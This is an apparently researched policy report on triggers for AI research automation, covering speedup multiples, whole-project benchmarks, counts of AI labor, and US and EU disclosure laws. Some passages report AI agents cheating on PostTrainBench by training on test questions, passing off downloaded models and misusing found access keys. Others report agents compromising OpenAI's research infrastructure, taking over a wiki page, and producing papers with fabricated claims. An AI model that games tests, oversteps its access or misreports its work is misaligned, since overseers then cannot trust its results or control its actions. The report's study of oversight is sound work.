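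Clymer and colleagues propose two thresholds, which came out of a two-day workshop with 20 participants. A company crosses Threshold One when giving up its AI agents would reduce its productivity more than laying off half of its software engineers and researchers. At that threshold, half the staff with AI would produce about as much as the full staff without it, which is roughly a parallel labor acceleration of two. The test needs no baseline year because it compares the two hypothetical losses at a single moment.

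Threshold Two concerns the capabilities a speedup could lead to. Agents would cross it if they could reach catastrophic capabilities quickly, for example within a year, using less than 100 times the computing power of a frontier training run and help from only a handful of people with ordinary technical skills. Catastrophic capabilities are those that could disrupt key government institutions or kill tens of millions of people. Clymer and colleagues don't give a metric for this threshold because they think the evidence for it is hard to specify in advance.

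The paper describes its thresholds as "communication tools, not triggers for action", though it recommends that by Threshold Two companies should rapidly tell their home governments about any catastrophic risks that arise from AI-accelerated research. OpenAI attaches internal responses to its levels, with tighter security at High and a halt to development at Critical until it has worked out adequate safeguards. A government that adopted any of these thresholds would have to add a duty to notify.

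### Why self-reports mislead

The best-known evidence against self-reports comes from a randomized trial that METR ran in 2025. Sixteen experienced open-source developers worked on 246 tasks in projects they already knew well, and METR randomly assigned each task to allow or forbid AI. The developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterward they believed it had cut it by 20%, but the tasks took 19% longer when they could use AI.

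The slowdown finding is out of date, since the developers were using the tools of early 2025. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes new data suggesting that more recent models speed developers up substantially. The gap between the developers' beliefs and their measured speed is more lasting evidence, because skilled people judging work they had just done got the direction of the effect wrong. Anthropic cites METR's research as one reason to doubt its own staff's fourfold estimate.

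When METR repeated the experiment with newer models, the results were unreliable because some developers refused to take part or withheld certain tasks. They expected AI to speed up that work and did not want to risk having to do it without AI. Suppose a developer has ten tasks, and AI would make three of them five times faster and the other seven slightly faster. If the developer withholds those three, the trial measures only the small gains. METR therefore thinks the true speedup was probably larger than the raw data showed.

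Many developers also now run several agents at once on different tasks. If a developer completes two tasks in parallel in three hours, and each would have taken three hours by hand, timing either task shows no improvement even though the developer has done twice as much work. METR is looking at alternatives, including automated analysis of coding agents' transcripts.

Surveys have overstated the speedup, while trials now probably understate it because the tasks where AI helps most drop out. A speedup measured in a trial can therefore serve as a rough lower limit for the people and tasks the trial covers. But these trials cover open-source developers writing code, so the limit may not hold for a frontier company's staff or for other parts of research.

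Greenblatt still considers careful surveys one of the best available ways to estimate labor acceleration, especially for models that the public can't use. He would rather survey employees who understand the different definitions and have thought about them than a representative sample. Ideally, an outside body would ask the same questions at every company, which would remove much of the confusion over meaning. But if the answers could trigger government action, the small group of employees surveyed, many with a financial stake in the company, would know which answers to avoid. Such a survey seems better suited to regular reporting than to serving as the only trigger.

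### What each multiple commits a government to

A progress multiple determines how quickly events move after the trigger goes off. The table shows this pace for four possible thresholds. It also shows how much labor acceleration each threshold would require under Greenblatt's formula, with no extra computing power, for three values of the exponent on labor.

| Progress multiple | Time to make one baseline year's progress | Labor acceleration, exponent 0.7 | Exponent 0.55 | Exponent 0.3 |
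|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 8 months | 2.2 | 2.8 | 6.5 |
| 2 | 6 months | 3.7 | 5.3 | 21 |
| 5 | 10 weeks | 16 | 34 | 660 |
| 10 | 5 weeks | 46 | 130 | 7,400 |

The entries above 30 are outside the range where Greenblatt trusts the formula, and the largest ones aren't reliable predictions. But they suggest that without much more computing power, AI would have to do almost all of the research for progress to reach five or ten times the old rate.

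A government that sets the trigger at 1.5 would have to act on changes that ordinary events could cause, such as a new training method or a large purchase of chips. The doubling time of METR's time horizons has fallen from about seven months to about 3.6 months, so progress on that measure is nearly twice as fast as before. This would have set off a 1.5 trigger whether or not AI research automation was the cause. Such a trigger might be acceptable if the response were only a meeting or more frequent reports from the companies.

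At a speedup of 2, Anthropic's number, a year brings two years' worth of progress. That is large enough to matter for policy but could be hard to detect. The forum post on OpenAI's framework cites an Epoch AI estimate of how long training methods take to double in efficiency, with a 95% interval from 4.5 to 14.3 months. The upper end is about three times the lower, so a doubling of speed could go unnoticed on that measure. A government that chose 2 would therefore have to decide in advance to act on disputed evidence.

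A threshold of 5 makes a mistaken reading much less likely, but during every three months of deliberation, AI would then make as much progress as it used to make in 15 months. OpenAI's requirement that the pace last for several months adds to the delay. At 10, a quarterly report could already be out of date by what used to be two and a half years of progress. Either threshold makes sense only for measures that a government has prepared beforehand and can put into effect within weeks. Getting from 2 to 5 could take little time if each improvement in AI speeds up the next.

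The baseline can affect these thresholds as much as the multiple does. Anthropic compares progress with the average for 2018 to 2024, and OpenAI compares it with 2024 alone. Suppose progress in 2024 was already 1.5 times as fast as the longer average. Anthropic's twofold threshold would then be a 1.33-fold speedup over OpenAI's baseline, and OpenAI's fivefold threshold would be a 7.5-fold speedup over Anthropic's. A law that combined one company's multiple with the other's baseline would set a threshold that neither company chose.

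A baseline that moves forward every year is riskier than a fixed one. If progress became 40% faster each year, a trigger set at twice the previous year's pace would never fire. The same trend, measured against a fixed starting year, would pass a twofold speedup early in the third year and a fivefold speedup before the end of the fifth.

The other option is to compare research with AI to research without it at the same time, as Threshold One does. This isolates AI's contribution, whereas a historical baseline also counts the effects of more chips and more staff. A government worried about fast progress from any source should prefer the historical baseline, but it needs the comparison without AI if it wants to know whether AI has begun to speed up its own development. That comparison gets harder every year. METR found that developers would not give up their AI tools, and fewer researchers will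 remember how long their work took without them.

A historical baseline also has a practical problem, since the tests that measured progress in 2024 may be useless now. On SWE-bench, for example, it took two years for models to go from scores in the low single digits to nearly solving the whole test. To use 2024 as its baseline, a government would need a measure that gives meaningful scores to both that year's models and much stronger ones, and it would have to calculate the 2024 rate of progress before it needed the trigger.

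## Triggering on AI that carries out whole research projects

A government could set its trigger at the point where AI reliably takes whole research projects from question to result without help. This is easier to observe than a speedup, since AI either completes a project on its own or doesn't. A speedup is hard to measure because it requires comparing the pace of research with an earlier or imagined pace.

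One argument for this milestone is that as long as people have to choose the experiments or check the results, a company can't go faster than they can, however many AI systems it runs. Once AI can do every step, the company can start as many projects as its chips allow. A system that is good only at coding would not meet the milestone because, as OpenAI points out, a failure at any step can hold up the whole process. Even a system that got each of the six phases of research right 90% of the time would complete only about half of its projects unaided. A success is also hard to dispute if it produces something outsiders can check, such as a trained model whose scores they can measure again.

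How demanding the milestone is depends on what people hand over at the start:

| Milestone | What people supply | What AI has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Rerun a paper | The paper, its code and its data | Get the code working and recover the result |
| Rebuild a paper | The paper's text | Write the code and run the experiments |
| Reach a set goal | A problem, a way to score it and a computing budget | Find a method that scores well |
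| Choose the problem | A broad field and a computing budget | Decide what is worth studying, then study it |
| Train a successor | Computing power | Develop a model stronger than itself |

### Reproducing published research

Reproducing a published paper's results is no longer useful as a warning trigger. CORE-Bench, a benchmark from 2024, tests whether an AI system can do this using the paper's code and data. According to Anthropic, AI systems succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024 and scored close to the maximum fifteen months later. A government that had chosen this trigger would have been warned by the spring of 2026, when people were still directing nearly all of the research at the leading companies.

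CORE-Bench includes only papers whose code is known to work. *RECLAIM* (Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues, 2026) uses 100 papers from NeurIPS 2025, a leading machine-learning conference, with whatever code and data had been released, working or not. For each paper, it selects the experiment that supports the main claim and needs the least computing, and sets the result to reproduce, the tolerance and the computing budget before any agent starts. The agents had to install the software, fix whatever broke and manage their own computing time. Among papers released with code, data and a trained model, the best agent reproduced 41%. The best rate fell to 27% where the agent had to train the model itself, and to 15% where it had only the text and public data and had to write the code.

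None of the four agents ran on a leading model from Anthropic, OpenAI or Google, so the best systems of late 2026 would probably do better. Many of the failures also look avoidable. Failed attempts used only 29% of their computing budget on average, and the most common mistake was to write the whole method without checking any part of it against the paper's numbers. Human researchers don't reach 100% either. Salunkhe and colleagues cite a long-running effort in which people reproduced 162 of 255 papers (64%) without using the authors' code.

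PaperBench, an older test of the same ability, has agents replicate 20 papers from a 2024 conference without seeing the authors' code. Its detailed grading rubrics, which the original authors helped write, give credit for each part of the work that an agent gets right. Partial credit shows more about where agents fail, but a trigger based on it would go off much earlier than one that requires the final number. On the papers where agents had to train the model, the best-scoring agent in Salunkhe and colleagues' study got at least a partial result 67% of the time and the full result 27% of the time. PaperBench is also old enough that a new model may have been trained on the papers' published code.

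Both kinds of test show whether AI can carry out a study that someone else has already designed and completed. Unlike a researcher starting a new project, an agent that reproduces a paper knows that the method works and what the answer should be.

### Reaching a set goal

Improving a model is closer to an AI company's daily work. *PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on post-training, the stage of development that turns a raw language model into a useful assistant. Each agent gets a small raw model, a target test such as competition mathematics or medical dialogue, internet access, and ten hours on one high-end chip. It gets no training data or starter code and has to find its own method. Four raw models and seven tests make 28 assignments, and the overall score is a weighted average of the trained models' results.

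In March 2026 the best agent, running on Claude Opus 4.6, scored 23.2%. The raw models score 7.5% without any training, and the finished versions that their developers released score 51.1%. By November, *TrainExplorer* (2026) reported 36.2% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and 39.0% for its own system. In about eight months, the best agents went from 36% to 72% of the way between the raw models' score and the finished models' score. This comparison left out November's strongest models.

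An agent that scored 51.1% still wouldn't have matched the developers' staff. A developer wants one model that is good at everything, whereas the agent prepares each model for a single test. That is how one agent got a Google model to score 89% on a test of using software tools, while Google's finished version scored 67%. The agent had far less computing power than Google, so the result is impressive, but it doesn't show that AI could do Google's post-training.

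The score also depends on the instructions and software around the AI model. *TrainExplorer* supplies these for an existing model, GLM-5.2. It draws on a library of more than 300 research papers and makes the agents change one part of the training at a time, so they can tell which change helped. The same model scored 31.7% in Claude Code, Anthropic's standard coding tool, and tried a different kind of training method much less often. A trigger that went off only when a company finished a new model would have missed *TrainExplorer*'s gain of more than seven points. How much of that gain to credit to AI is also debatable, because people designed the procedure.

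Some agents cheated by training on the test questions, submitting a finished model they had downloaded as their own, or using access keys they had found to generate training data without permission. Rank and colleagues used another AI model to check for swapped models and for test questions in the training data, and gave any run it flagged the raw model's score. A success is therefore hard to dispute only if someone has checked how the agent achieved it.

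### Anthropic's weak-to-strong experiment

In April 2026, Anthropic published the most striking result so far on a set goal, from an experiment it calls its first demonstration of Claude running an open-ended research project end to end. Claude worked on whether a weak AI model can reliably supervise a stronger one, which matters for safety because people may one day have to supervise AI systems more capable than they are.

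Researchers can score a solution by how much of a performance gap it closes. The bottom of the gap is how well the weak model does on its own, and the top is how well the strong model does after training on correct answers. The share recovered is

(result − bottom) / (top − bottom)

If the weak model scored 60% and the strong model could reach 80%, a method that brought the strong model to 70% would recover half of the gap. Anthropic reports that two human researchers recovered about 23% of the gap in roughly a week, and that a group of Claude agents recovered 97% after working for 800 hours in total and using about $18,000 of computing. The agents came up with hypotheses, designed and ran every experiment, and shared their findings with one another.

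People had chosen the problem and written the scoring rubric. This was a large contribution, because it meant the agents had a number to improve and could quickly tell whether an idea had worked. Most research problems don't come with such a score. The agents also had more time. Two people working 40 hours each would have spent about 80 hours, a tenth of the agents' total, and the experiment doesn't show how far they would have got with 800. But AI can speed up research even if it uses more hours than people would. At $50 an hour, the least METR pays people for its test tasks, 800 hours of human work would cost $40,000, not counting computing, and take two people ten weeks.

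The method did not transfer cleanly to models of the size Anthropic releases, possibly because the agents, after hundreds of hours of improving one score on small models, had found something that worked only under those conditions. Human researchers have the same problem with small experiments, and part of their skill is guessing which results will hold at full scale. The experiment shows that AI can take a well-defined problem from hypothesis to result, but not that the result would have been useful to the company.

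### Choosing the problem

The automated pipeline that Chan and colleagues cite, which its developers described in *Nature* in March 2026, went further by generating its own ideas. Its paper passed peer review at a conference workshop. A government whose trigger was "AI produces a publishable research paper without help" could have argued that AI had crossed it.

Peer review is a poor basis for that decision, though, because reviewers seldom check whether a paper's results are real. Salunkhe and colleagues describe a later study in which an automated reviewer accepted ten of 45 papers from six automated research systems. When people reviewed those ten, 59% of their reviews reported fabricated or unsupported claims. Salunkhe and colleagues also cite a case in which AI reviewers gave a system's papers an average of 6.1 out of 10 and human reviewers gave them 3.8. A company could probably meet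 or avoid a trigger based on accepted papers by choosing who reviewed them.

Anthropic has more direct evidence about judgment in everyday research. It searched its records for 129 moments when a researcher had taken a wrong turn, showed its models only the work up to that point, and asked what they would do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, judged whether the model's or the researcher's next step was better. Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025, won 51% of the time, and Claude Mythos Preview won 64% of the time in April 2026. At 127 other moments, when the researcher had chosen well, the models' suggestions were better only about 20% of the time.

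The test shows improvement on only a small part of the skill. Picking the next step in an investigation takes less foresight than deciding which investigation deserves a month of work and a large share of the company's chips. Outsiders would also struggle to test skill at the larger decision, because it may take a year to find out whether a research direction was good, and nobody learns what the rejected directions would have produced.

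### OpenAI's intern and Anthropic's 26%

Companies have begun to announce their own milestones. *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* (eWeek, 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, set two goals in October 2025: an intern-level research assistant by September 2026 and a more capable AI researcher by March 2028. On September 6, 2026, OpenAI said that its automated research intern had met the first goal.

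In the table's terms, the intern is a system that reaches set goals. A person defines the task and judges the result. Agents still needed help on many of the tasks they completed, and OpenAI found that high-level planning made up a minimal share of what its agents wrote. The company based its announcement on its own measurements and set no public test for the system to pass.

OpenAI's goal for March 2028 is an automated researcher that makes progress on AI and its safety under human supervision, and whose work leads to repeated improvements. "Supervision" could mean anything from approving each experiment to reading a monthly summary. If OpenAI announces on schedule that it has succeeded, outsiders won't know how much supervision it means unless it has defined the goal more precisely by then.

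By Anthropic's own published measurement, AI completed 26% of the company's R&D work in August with only high-level supervision. *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* (Campbell, 2026) reported the figure in September. This is a better measure than AI's share of code because it takes account of how much direction the AI needed.

Still, the figure doesn't show how many whole projects AI carries out. The automated work may be small pieces spread across the company, with people still taking part in every project, or it may be concentrated, with AI doing about a quarter of the projects almost alone. The share also depends on whether it counts tasks or time. Suppose a team completes ten one-day analyses and one 20-day project, and AI does all the analyses but none of the project. AI has then done 91% of the tasks but a third of the work by time. A government using this share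 as a trigger would have to specify which of the two it counts, and would need an outside check on what the company counts as high-level supervision.

An outside trial was less favorable to AI. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six AI models real tasks from Epoch AI's work. None met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees, not even the two in the title, which ranked highest on its index of AI capability. Epoch AI doesn't build frontier models, so the tasks differ from those at Anthropic or OpenAI. But the trial suggests that a company can hand over a growing share of its work to AI systems that could not yet replace an employee.

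### Large speedups while people are still involved

The main objection to this trigger is that it may come too late. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6, or any weaker Anthropic model, automating R&D in any field. In May 2026 METR reviewed the report's section on automated R&D and objected that this argument overlooked the possibility that AI might substantially speed up AI research before automating all of it. METR kept the objection in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which took account of changes to the report.

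METR also considered Anthropic's staff survey weak evidence because the sample was small, the answer options were coarse, and the company had counted one missing answer as negative. METR still agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low, because its own evaluations indicated that the model could not do the R&D in key fields and nobody had publicly reported that it had automated one.

Simple arithmetic supports METR's objection. Suppose AI takes over everything in a project except the choice of problem and the final judgment of the result, which used to take people a fifth of their time. If AI does its part almost instantly, each researcher can complete five times as many projects, although AI completes none of them alone. Greenblatt's formula from Redwood Research then gives these results, if the company has no extra computing power:

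| Share of the work people still do | Largest possible labor acceleration | Progress multiple |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 1.3 |
| 20% | 5 | 1.9 |
| 5% | 20 | 3.8 |

The last row is close to a case that Anthropic describes, in which people spend most of their time setting directions, which is a single-digit percentage of the work, and Claude does the rest. AI progress could then be almost four times as fast while people still chose every problem. Anthropic also argues that most AI progress comes from making something larger, seeing what breaks and fixing it, and only rarely from brilliant ideas. AI already does that kind of work well. If Anthropic is right, AI could speed up research a great deal without learning to choose problems.

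These are upper limits, because they assume that people can direct 20 times as many projects as before without choosing or checking them less carefully. But there is some evidence that the speedup has already begun. METR studied Anthropic's internal data between August and October 2026. According to a summary on the website Globaia, METR found that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as in an earlier period, mostly because of AI. It also found that AI could not yet make very important contributions on its own to the central parts of training a model, so a trigger that required AI to train its successor would not have gone off.

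This makes the later rows of the first table unsuitable for a first warning, though they could still justify a stronger response. As long as people do a fifth of the work, their time limits how fast research can go, and they see every project. Once AI can do the research without them, that limit disappears, and the company may lose its best chance of noticing that something has gone wrong. A government could ask for more frequent reports when AI reliably reaches goals that people set, and prepare to restrict automated research when AI starts to choose its own problems successfully.

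### A test that a government could repeat

CSET concluded in January 2026 that existing benchmarks and other evidence were not enough to measure automated AI research, so a government would need its own test. The best milestone to build it on is reaching a set research goal, because that requires original work but still has a result that an outsider can check. AI has already passed the test of rerunning papers, and people can't yet agree on how to grade how well an AI chooses a problem.

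The evaluator could draw 40 projects from those a company's researchers completed in the previous three months. For each one, the AI system would get the question, the measure of success and the computing budget the researchers had used, but not their method or result. As with the coding test, these projects would have to stay out of the company's training data. Public tasks will not remain a good test for long, because developers are starting to train on similar ones. *Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo* (2026) describes a system that generates large numbers of such tasks for training agents. To compare companies, the evaluator could add a set of newly published papers each year, as Salunkhe and colleagues propose for their benchmark. Computing for each paper would cost less than $200 at the price they use, because they limit it to 96 chip-hours.

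Before seeing the projects, the company would submit its strongest internal model together with the software it uses to run that model as a researcher. Otherwise the result might reflect a poor setup. The evaluator would repeat each project at least three times, because results vary a lot between runs. When Rank and colleagues repeated their test on software tools with Claude Opus 4.6, the average score was about 76%, with a standard deviation of 18 points.

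Graders would work from the logs and saved outputs, never from the AI's own account of what it did. Salunkhe and colleagues used a separate AI model as the grader and had people score the same runs without seeing its grades, a sensible way to limit costs and still check the grader. Their grader did not rerun the experiments. In a government test, someone should rerun the experiments for at least a sample of the successes, on a larger model than the one the AI worked with. Doing so would have exposed the weakness in the weak-to-strong result.

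A possible threshold is that the AI matches the researchers' result on half of the projects without human help. With 40 projects, the margin of error would be about 15 percentage points either way, so the rule would have to state whether a result of 42% crosses the threshold. The evaluator should also record how many hours of human help each remaining project needs to succeed. If projects that used to take 100 hours of people's time now take 20, the company may be near a fivefold labor acceleration even if AI completes very few projects alone. Reporting these hours would answer much of METR's objection, since they would show a large speedup before the pass rate reached the threshold.

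The same design won't work for training a successor, because a full training run takes too long. The evaluator could instead ask the AI to develop a small model from scratch, using the same computing budget as a small model the company built a year earlier, and compare the two. A better model would not prove that AI could build a full-size successor, since some problems appear only at scale. Evaluators should run both versions, like the coding test, without waiting for a model's public release. Chan and colleagues suggest that governments consider requiring independent evaluation before companies deploy AI systems internally.

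## Triggering on how much AI labor works inside the labs

A government could also set a trigger that goes off when the amount of AI labor in a company's research, or its share of the total research effort, reaches a set level. Tests of coding or of whole projects measure what AI can do, but that ability speeds up research only when a company uses it. A million copies of a good research agent could matter more than the few copies of a slightly better one that the company has enough chips to run.

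A trigger based on AI labor inside the labs would direct attention to where the strongest systems are first used. GPT-4 was available inside OpenAI for six months before its public release, as Pistillo (2025) of Apollo Research, an AI safety organization, notes in *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act*. Outsiders can't see such use, but the company has records of most of it because computing time is expensive and someone has to schedule it. In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) expect that frontier companies already track their computing meticulously.

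An auditor could also check these records against each other. The chip-hours a company reports for each kind of work have to add up to the total hours its chips ran, so running many undeclared agents would leave chip-hours unaccounted for. Staff surveys can't be checked this way. Logs also accumulate every day, whereas a new test takes months to build.

### OpenAI's count

In September 2026 OpenAI published unusually detailed figures on its own use of AI agents. By mid-August, agents in its research organization were running for 3.1 workdays for every workday of human labor. Before June, their total running time had been less than the staff's working time, so the ratio at least tripled in about two and a half months.

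The median researcher, ranked by use of agents, was using more than $600 worth of AI a day at OpenAI's customer prices, and the 90th-percentile researcher was using more than $7,000 worth. Over 250 working days, that comes to more than $150,000 and $1.75 million a year. A growing number of researchers were running four or more agents at once.

The 3.1 figure measures running time. eWeek calculates that it equals 24.8 agent-hours per eight-hour human workday, including time run by subagents, which other agents start. The figure doesn't mean the agents did three days' worth of research for each day the staff worked. OpenAI counts everyone in the research organization as a researcher, including people who build infrastructure or manage projects. Its figures cover most, but not all, of these employees' use of coding agents, and the company calls its measurement preliminary.

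A trigger set at one agent-workday per human workday would have gone off in the summer of 2026. If the ratio had kept tripling at the same rate, it would have passed ten by early November. But there is no evidence that OpenAI's research became three times as fast over the summer. A government that set its trigger at a round number would have little idea what that number meant for the pace of research.

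### Choosing what to count

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* proposes 14 metrics, including two alternatives to agent-workdays for counting AI labor. The first is how a company divides its computing power among training, experiments, running AI systems for its own staff and running them for customers. Comparing staff use with customer use helps separate automation from ordinary growth. If both double, the company may just be getting bigger, but if only staff use doubles, AI is probably doing more of the company's research.

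The other metric is the capital share of R&D spending:

capital share = computing costs for R&D / total R&D spending × 100

The capital share of research spending should rise as AI takes over work from people. Companies already keep the accounts needed to calculate it, and disclosing it would reveal less to competitors than a full breakdown of computing would. But spending on training runs can easily obscure the rise. If a company spends $2 billion a year on research staff, $7 billion on computing for training and experiments, and $1 billion on running AI researchers, its capital share is 80%. Doubling its spending on AI researchers raises the share only to about 82%, even though the company then spends as much on AI labor as on people.

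The ratio of spending on AI labor to spending on staff would show the change much better, rising from 0.5 to 1 in this example. To calculate it, a regulator would need the company to report computing for AI researchers separately from computing for experiments. Chan and colleagues ask for the same breakdown in their September paper on the intelligence explosion, though they want it to estimate how much progress each increase in research effort produces.

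A fourth possibility is to count the agents running at once. This is the easiest number to picture but probably also the easiest to distort, since a company can give the same job to one agent or split it among ten subagents.

| Quantity | Can rise without more AI research if | Can miss growth in AI research if |
|---|---|---|
| Agent-workdays per human workday | Agents spend longer on failed attempts | Each agent works faster |
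| Share of computing that runs AI researchers | The company postpones a large training run | Total computing grows just as fast |
| Spending on AI labor against spending on staff | The price of computing rises | The price of AI labor falls |
| Agents running at once | One job goes to many subagents | Each agent takes on larger jobs |

### How large the AI workforce could become

Chan and colleagues estimate that one company could run the equivalent of 20 million researchers, which suggests how far these counts could climb. Because they are uncertain how many tokens correspond to one researcher's working day, their range runs from 2 million researchers at 5 million tokens a day to 200 million at 50,000.

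The estimate assumes that AI systems as good as expert researchers would cost the same to run as today's systems. If they cost ten times as much, the central figure would fall to 2 million and the lowest to 200,000. The calculation also uses all of OpenAI's computing power for running models, including what it needs for paying customers, but 5% of that capacity would still support a million AI researchers on the original central estimate.

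This capacity would make a poor trigger because OpenAI already has it but still lacks AI good enough to do the work of expert researchers. The estimate also suggests a problem with counting the AI labor in actual use. Once the systems are good enough, a company could expand its AI workforce as fast as it could reassign chips, without building or buying anything. Going from three agents per person to 300 might take weeks. The count would then rise as research accelerated, giving governments almost no lead time.

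More efficient software would enlarge the workforce further, even on the same chips. Chan and colleagues cite research showing that the price of running a model at a given level of ability has fallen between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the level. A fixed budget would buy 100 times as much AI labor after about two years at the slower rate, or about eight months at the faster one. Some of the fall comes from cheaper hardware, so software improvements alone would take longer to produce the same increase.

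Falling AI prices make any threshold in dollars unreliable. If a company quadrupled its AI labor in a year while the price fell to one-ninth, its spending would drop by more than half, and a regulator watching the budget would conclude that automation was declining. Counting tokens avoids the price problem but doesn't account for quality, because a better model may solve a task in 100,000 tokens that an older one failed to solve in a million.

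### More labor without more research

AI labor is an input to research, and a company can use more of it without getting more research done. If a researcher gives the same bug to four agents and keeps the best fix, the company logs four times as much labor as if one agent had fixed it, and it would log the same amount if all four failed. An hour of agent time therefore doesn't correspond to a fixed number of human hours. It could replace much more than an hour of human work, since agents finish many tasks several times faster than people, or it could replace none.

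OpenAI has some evidence that its agents are replacing human help. Several teams used to hold office hours for researchers whose experiments had run into trouble. Attendance fell during 2026, and one team stopped holding them. Fewer people also posted in one of the main internal technical support channels, and as far as OpenAI knows, they had not moved to another channel staffed by people. This is better evidence than running time because it shows a declining need for human labor. But it concerns only troubleshooting, and a company can automate all of its troubleshooting while people still decide what to study.

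Another weakness of comparing AI labor with human labor is that the ratio can rise without any increase in AI labor. If a company laid off half its researchers and changed nothing else, its agent-workdays per human workday would double, but its research would probably slow down. A regulator should therefore ask for total AI labor and the number of staff as well as the ratio.

### Relabeling work and moving it

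Companies have reasons to report both high and low numbers. OpenAI used the 3.1 figure in an essay about its business to illustrate how better models make more work worth doing. As long as a high count impresses customers, companies will be tempted to count generously. If the count could trigger a government response, they would be tempted to understate automation, a risk that *Measuring AI R&D Automation* warns about.

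A company could understate its AI research labor without lying. It could assign its research agents to a product team, describe their work as testing, or leave out subagents. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, point out that a system that helps to build its successor is both doing research and doing a job the company relies on, so either label is defensible. They suggest basing obligations on what a system does, such as whether the company depends on its work or whether it can reach sensitive infrastructure. But regulators would find it hard to verify the company's answers. Kwon and Casper also discuss a limit on cumulative inference compute, which is all the computing a company has used to run a model rather than train it. That limit is harder to game, although it may not track risk very well.

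Labs can easily change how they use computing, as OpenAI did in the summer of 2026. On July 20, after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, the company temporarily shut down a service it used for training. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. On August 7, it restricted its Astra model to more secure environments because of early evidence that the model might have critical cyber capabilities.

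In the following week, the chips allocated to Astra-class models fell by 59.2% in the reinforcement learning work that OpenAI analyzed. The allocation to its other models rose by 17.2%, which offset about 85% of the drop. These figures imply that Astra-class models had been using about a quarter of the chips, and that the total allocation fell by only about 2%. A government that monitored only Astra-class models would have seen chip use fall by more than half, although total use hardly changed.

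These chips were used for training and experiments rather than for research agents, and the figures cover one week at one company. The work that replaced Astra was also presumably less valuable, since OpenAI hadn't given it the chips earlier. But a company could probably switch its research agents to another model at least as easily as OpenAI reassigned these chips. A count of AI labor should therefore cover every model a company uses, including any it rents from competitors. For the same reason, a government that restricts one model after a warning should expect most of the freed computing power to go to other research.

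### What the law makes companies disclose

OpenAI says that the law should require it and other companies to publicly track their progress toward self-improvement. For now, the companies choose what to publish. In the same week that OpenAI published its figures, Fortune (2026) reported evidence that a group of OpenAI's agents had taken over a German wiki page and that the company had not disclosed it.

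Several laws cover internal deployment. California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect at the start of 2027, according to *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, 2026). SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a framework for managing risk and to send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. The summaries are due every three months or on another reasonable schedule, according to the California Legislature's analysis of the bill. Kwon and Casper find nearly identical provisions in the New York law, which also requires large developers to register with the state.

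A company could comply with both laws without saying how much AI labor it uses. The state receives summaries of the company's conclusions about risk, not the data behind them, and neither law provides for independent checks. The amount of AI labor can also change greatly in the three months between reports. In less time than that, OpenAI's agents went from working fewer hours than its staff to working three times as many. Kwon and Casper contrast this reporting with the oversight of nuclear power, where US inspectors work on site and can see monitoring data in real time.

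Enforcement is also weak. According to Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), enforcement will depend on media reports, whistleblower tips and the suspicions of California's attorney general. Late amendments cut the maximum civil penalty from $10 million to $1 million and removed risk assessments of internal models from the public disclosures, according to a California Assembly committee analysis. The new maximum equals the value, at customer prices, of the AI that a researcher at the 90th percentile of use at OpenAI uses in about seven months.

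It is unclear whether European Union law even covers internal deployment. The AI Act applies to companies that put an AI system into service in the EU, which includes supplying it "for own use". Pistillo argues that this covers a system that a developer makes available to its own staff in the EU. The argument is harder to make for research done in California, and might depend on whether people in the EU use the results.

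General-purpose models, the kind that do AI research, raise a further difficulty because the Act's duties for them begin when a company places them on the market. Recital 97, an explanatory note at the start of the Act, counts a model as on the market once its developer builds it into a system and puts that system into service. Kwon and Casper think this would cover most models that companies rely on internally. But the same recital exempts a company's own model if it is used for "purely internal processes" that are not essential to providing a product or service to others and do not affect people's rights. A developer could claim that its research agents qualify for this exemption, and a regulator could reply that the agents build the company's next product.

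The Act also exempts systems that a company develops and uses solely for scientific research. Pistillo reads this exemption narrowly. A model built to study how deception arises in AI would be exempt, but one that makes training more efficient would not, because it serves product development. Pistillo concedes that the distinction is blurry, since a discovery from pure research may be used in the next model.

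The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI comes closest to requiring companies to report on AI labor. It lists the ability to automate AI R&D as a source of systemic risk. Companies that sign it must describe in their model reports how they use a model to develop other models, and how they plan to use other AI systems to improve it over the next six months, but they don't have to quantify that use. Kwon and Casper add that the detailed reports are due only when a model goes on the market, so for purely internal systems regulators mostly see a general account of the company's procedures.

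A numerical threshold would be easier to add to the American laws. California and New York both require a company to review its risk assessments when it decides to use a model "extensively internally", but neither defines "extensively". Kwon and Casper suggest that regulatory guidance or new rules could clarify such terms. A regulator with that authority could define extensive use as, say, one agent-workday of research for every human workday, counted across all of a company's models. Crossing that threshold could oblige a company to report its total AI labor, computing and staff every month. It should not count as a warning of an intelligence explosion, because OpenAI would already have crossed it. If AI labor then tripled within a quarter, the regulator could order the tests of coding and whole projects without waiting for the next model.

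Someone would still have to verify the numbers. Illinois is the first state to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explains in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). Those audits begin in 2028, and OpenAI aims to have its automated researcher by March of that year.

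## One threshold or many indicators

A composite indicator is harder to misread than a single measure. A count of AI labor can triple because the agents are doing useless work, and a test of whole projects can show an ability that a company has too few chips to use. If both measures rise together, useless work and a shortage of chips are less likely explanations. The advantage of a single threshold is that a government can act on it without first settling what the evidence means.

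### Fourteen metrics

The fullest list of measures comes from *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, the March 2026 paper in which Chan and colleagues proposed tracking the capital share. They describe 14 metrics in four groups and argue that no single metric tracks automation perfectly, but that different ones can make up for each other's weaknesses.

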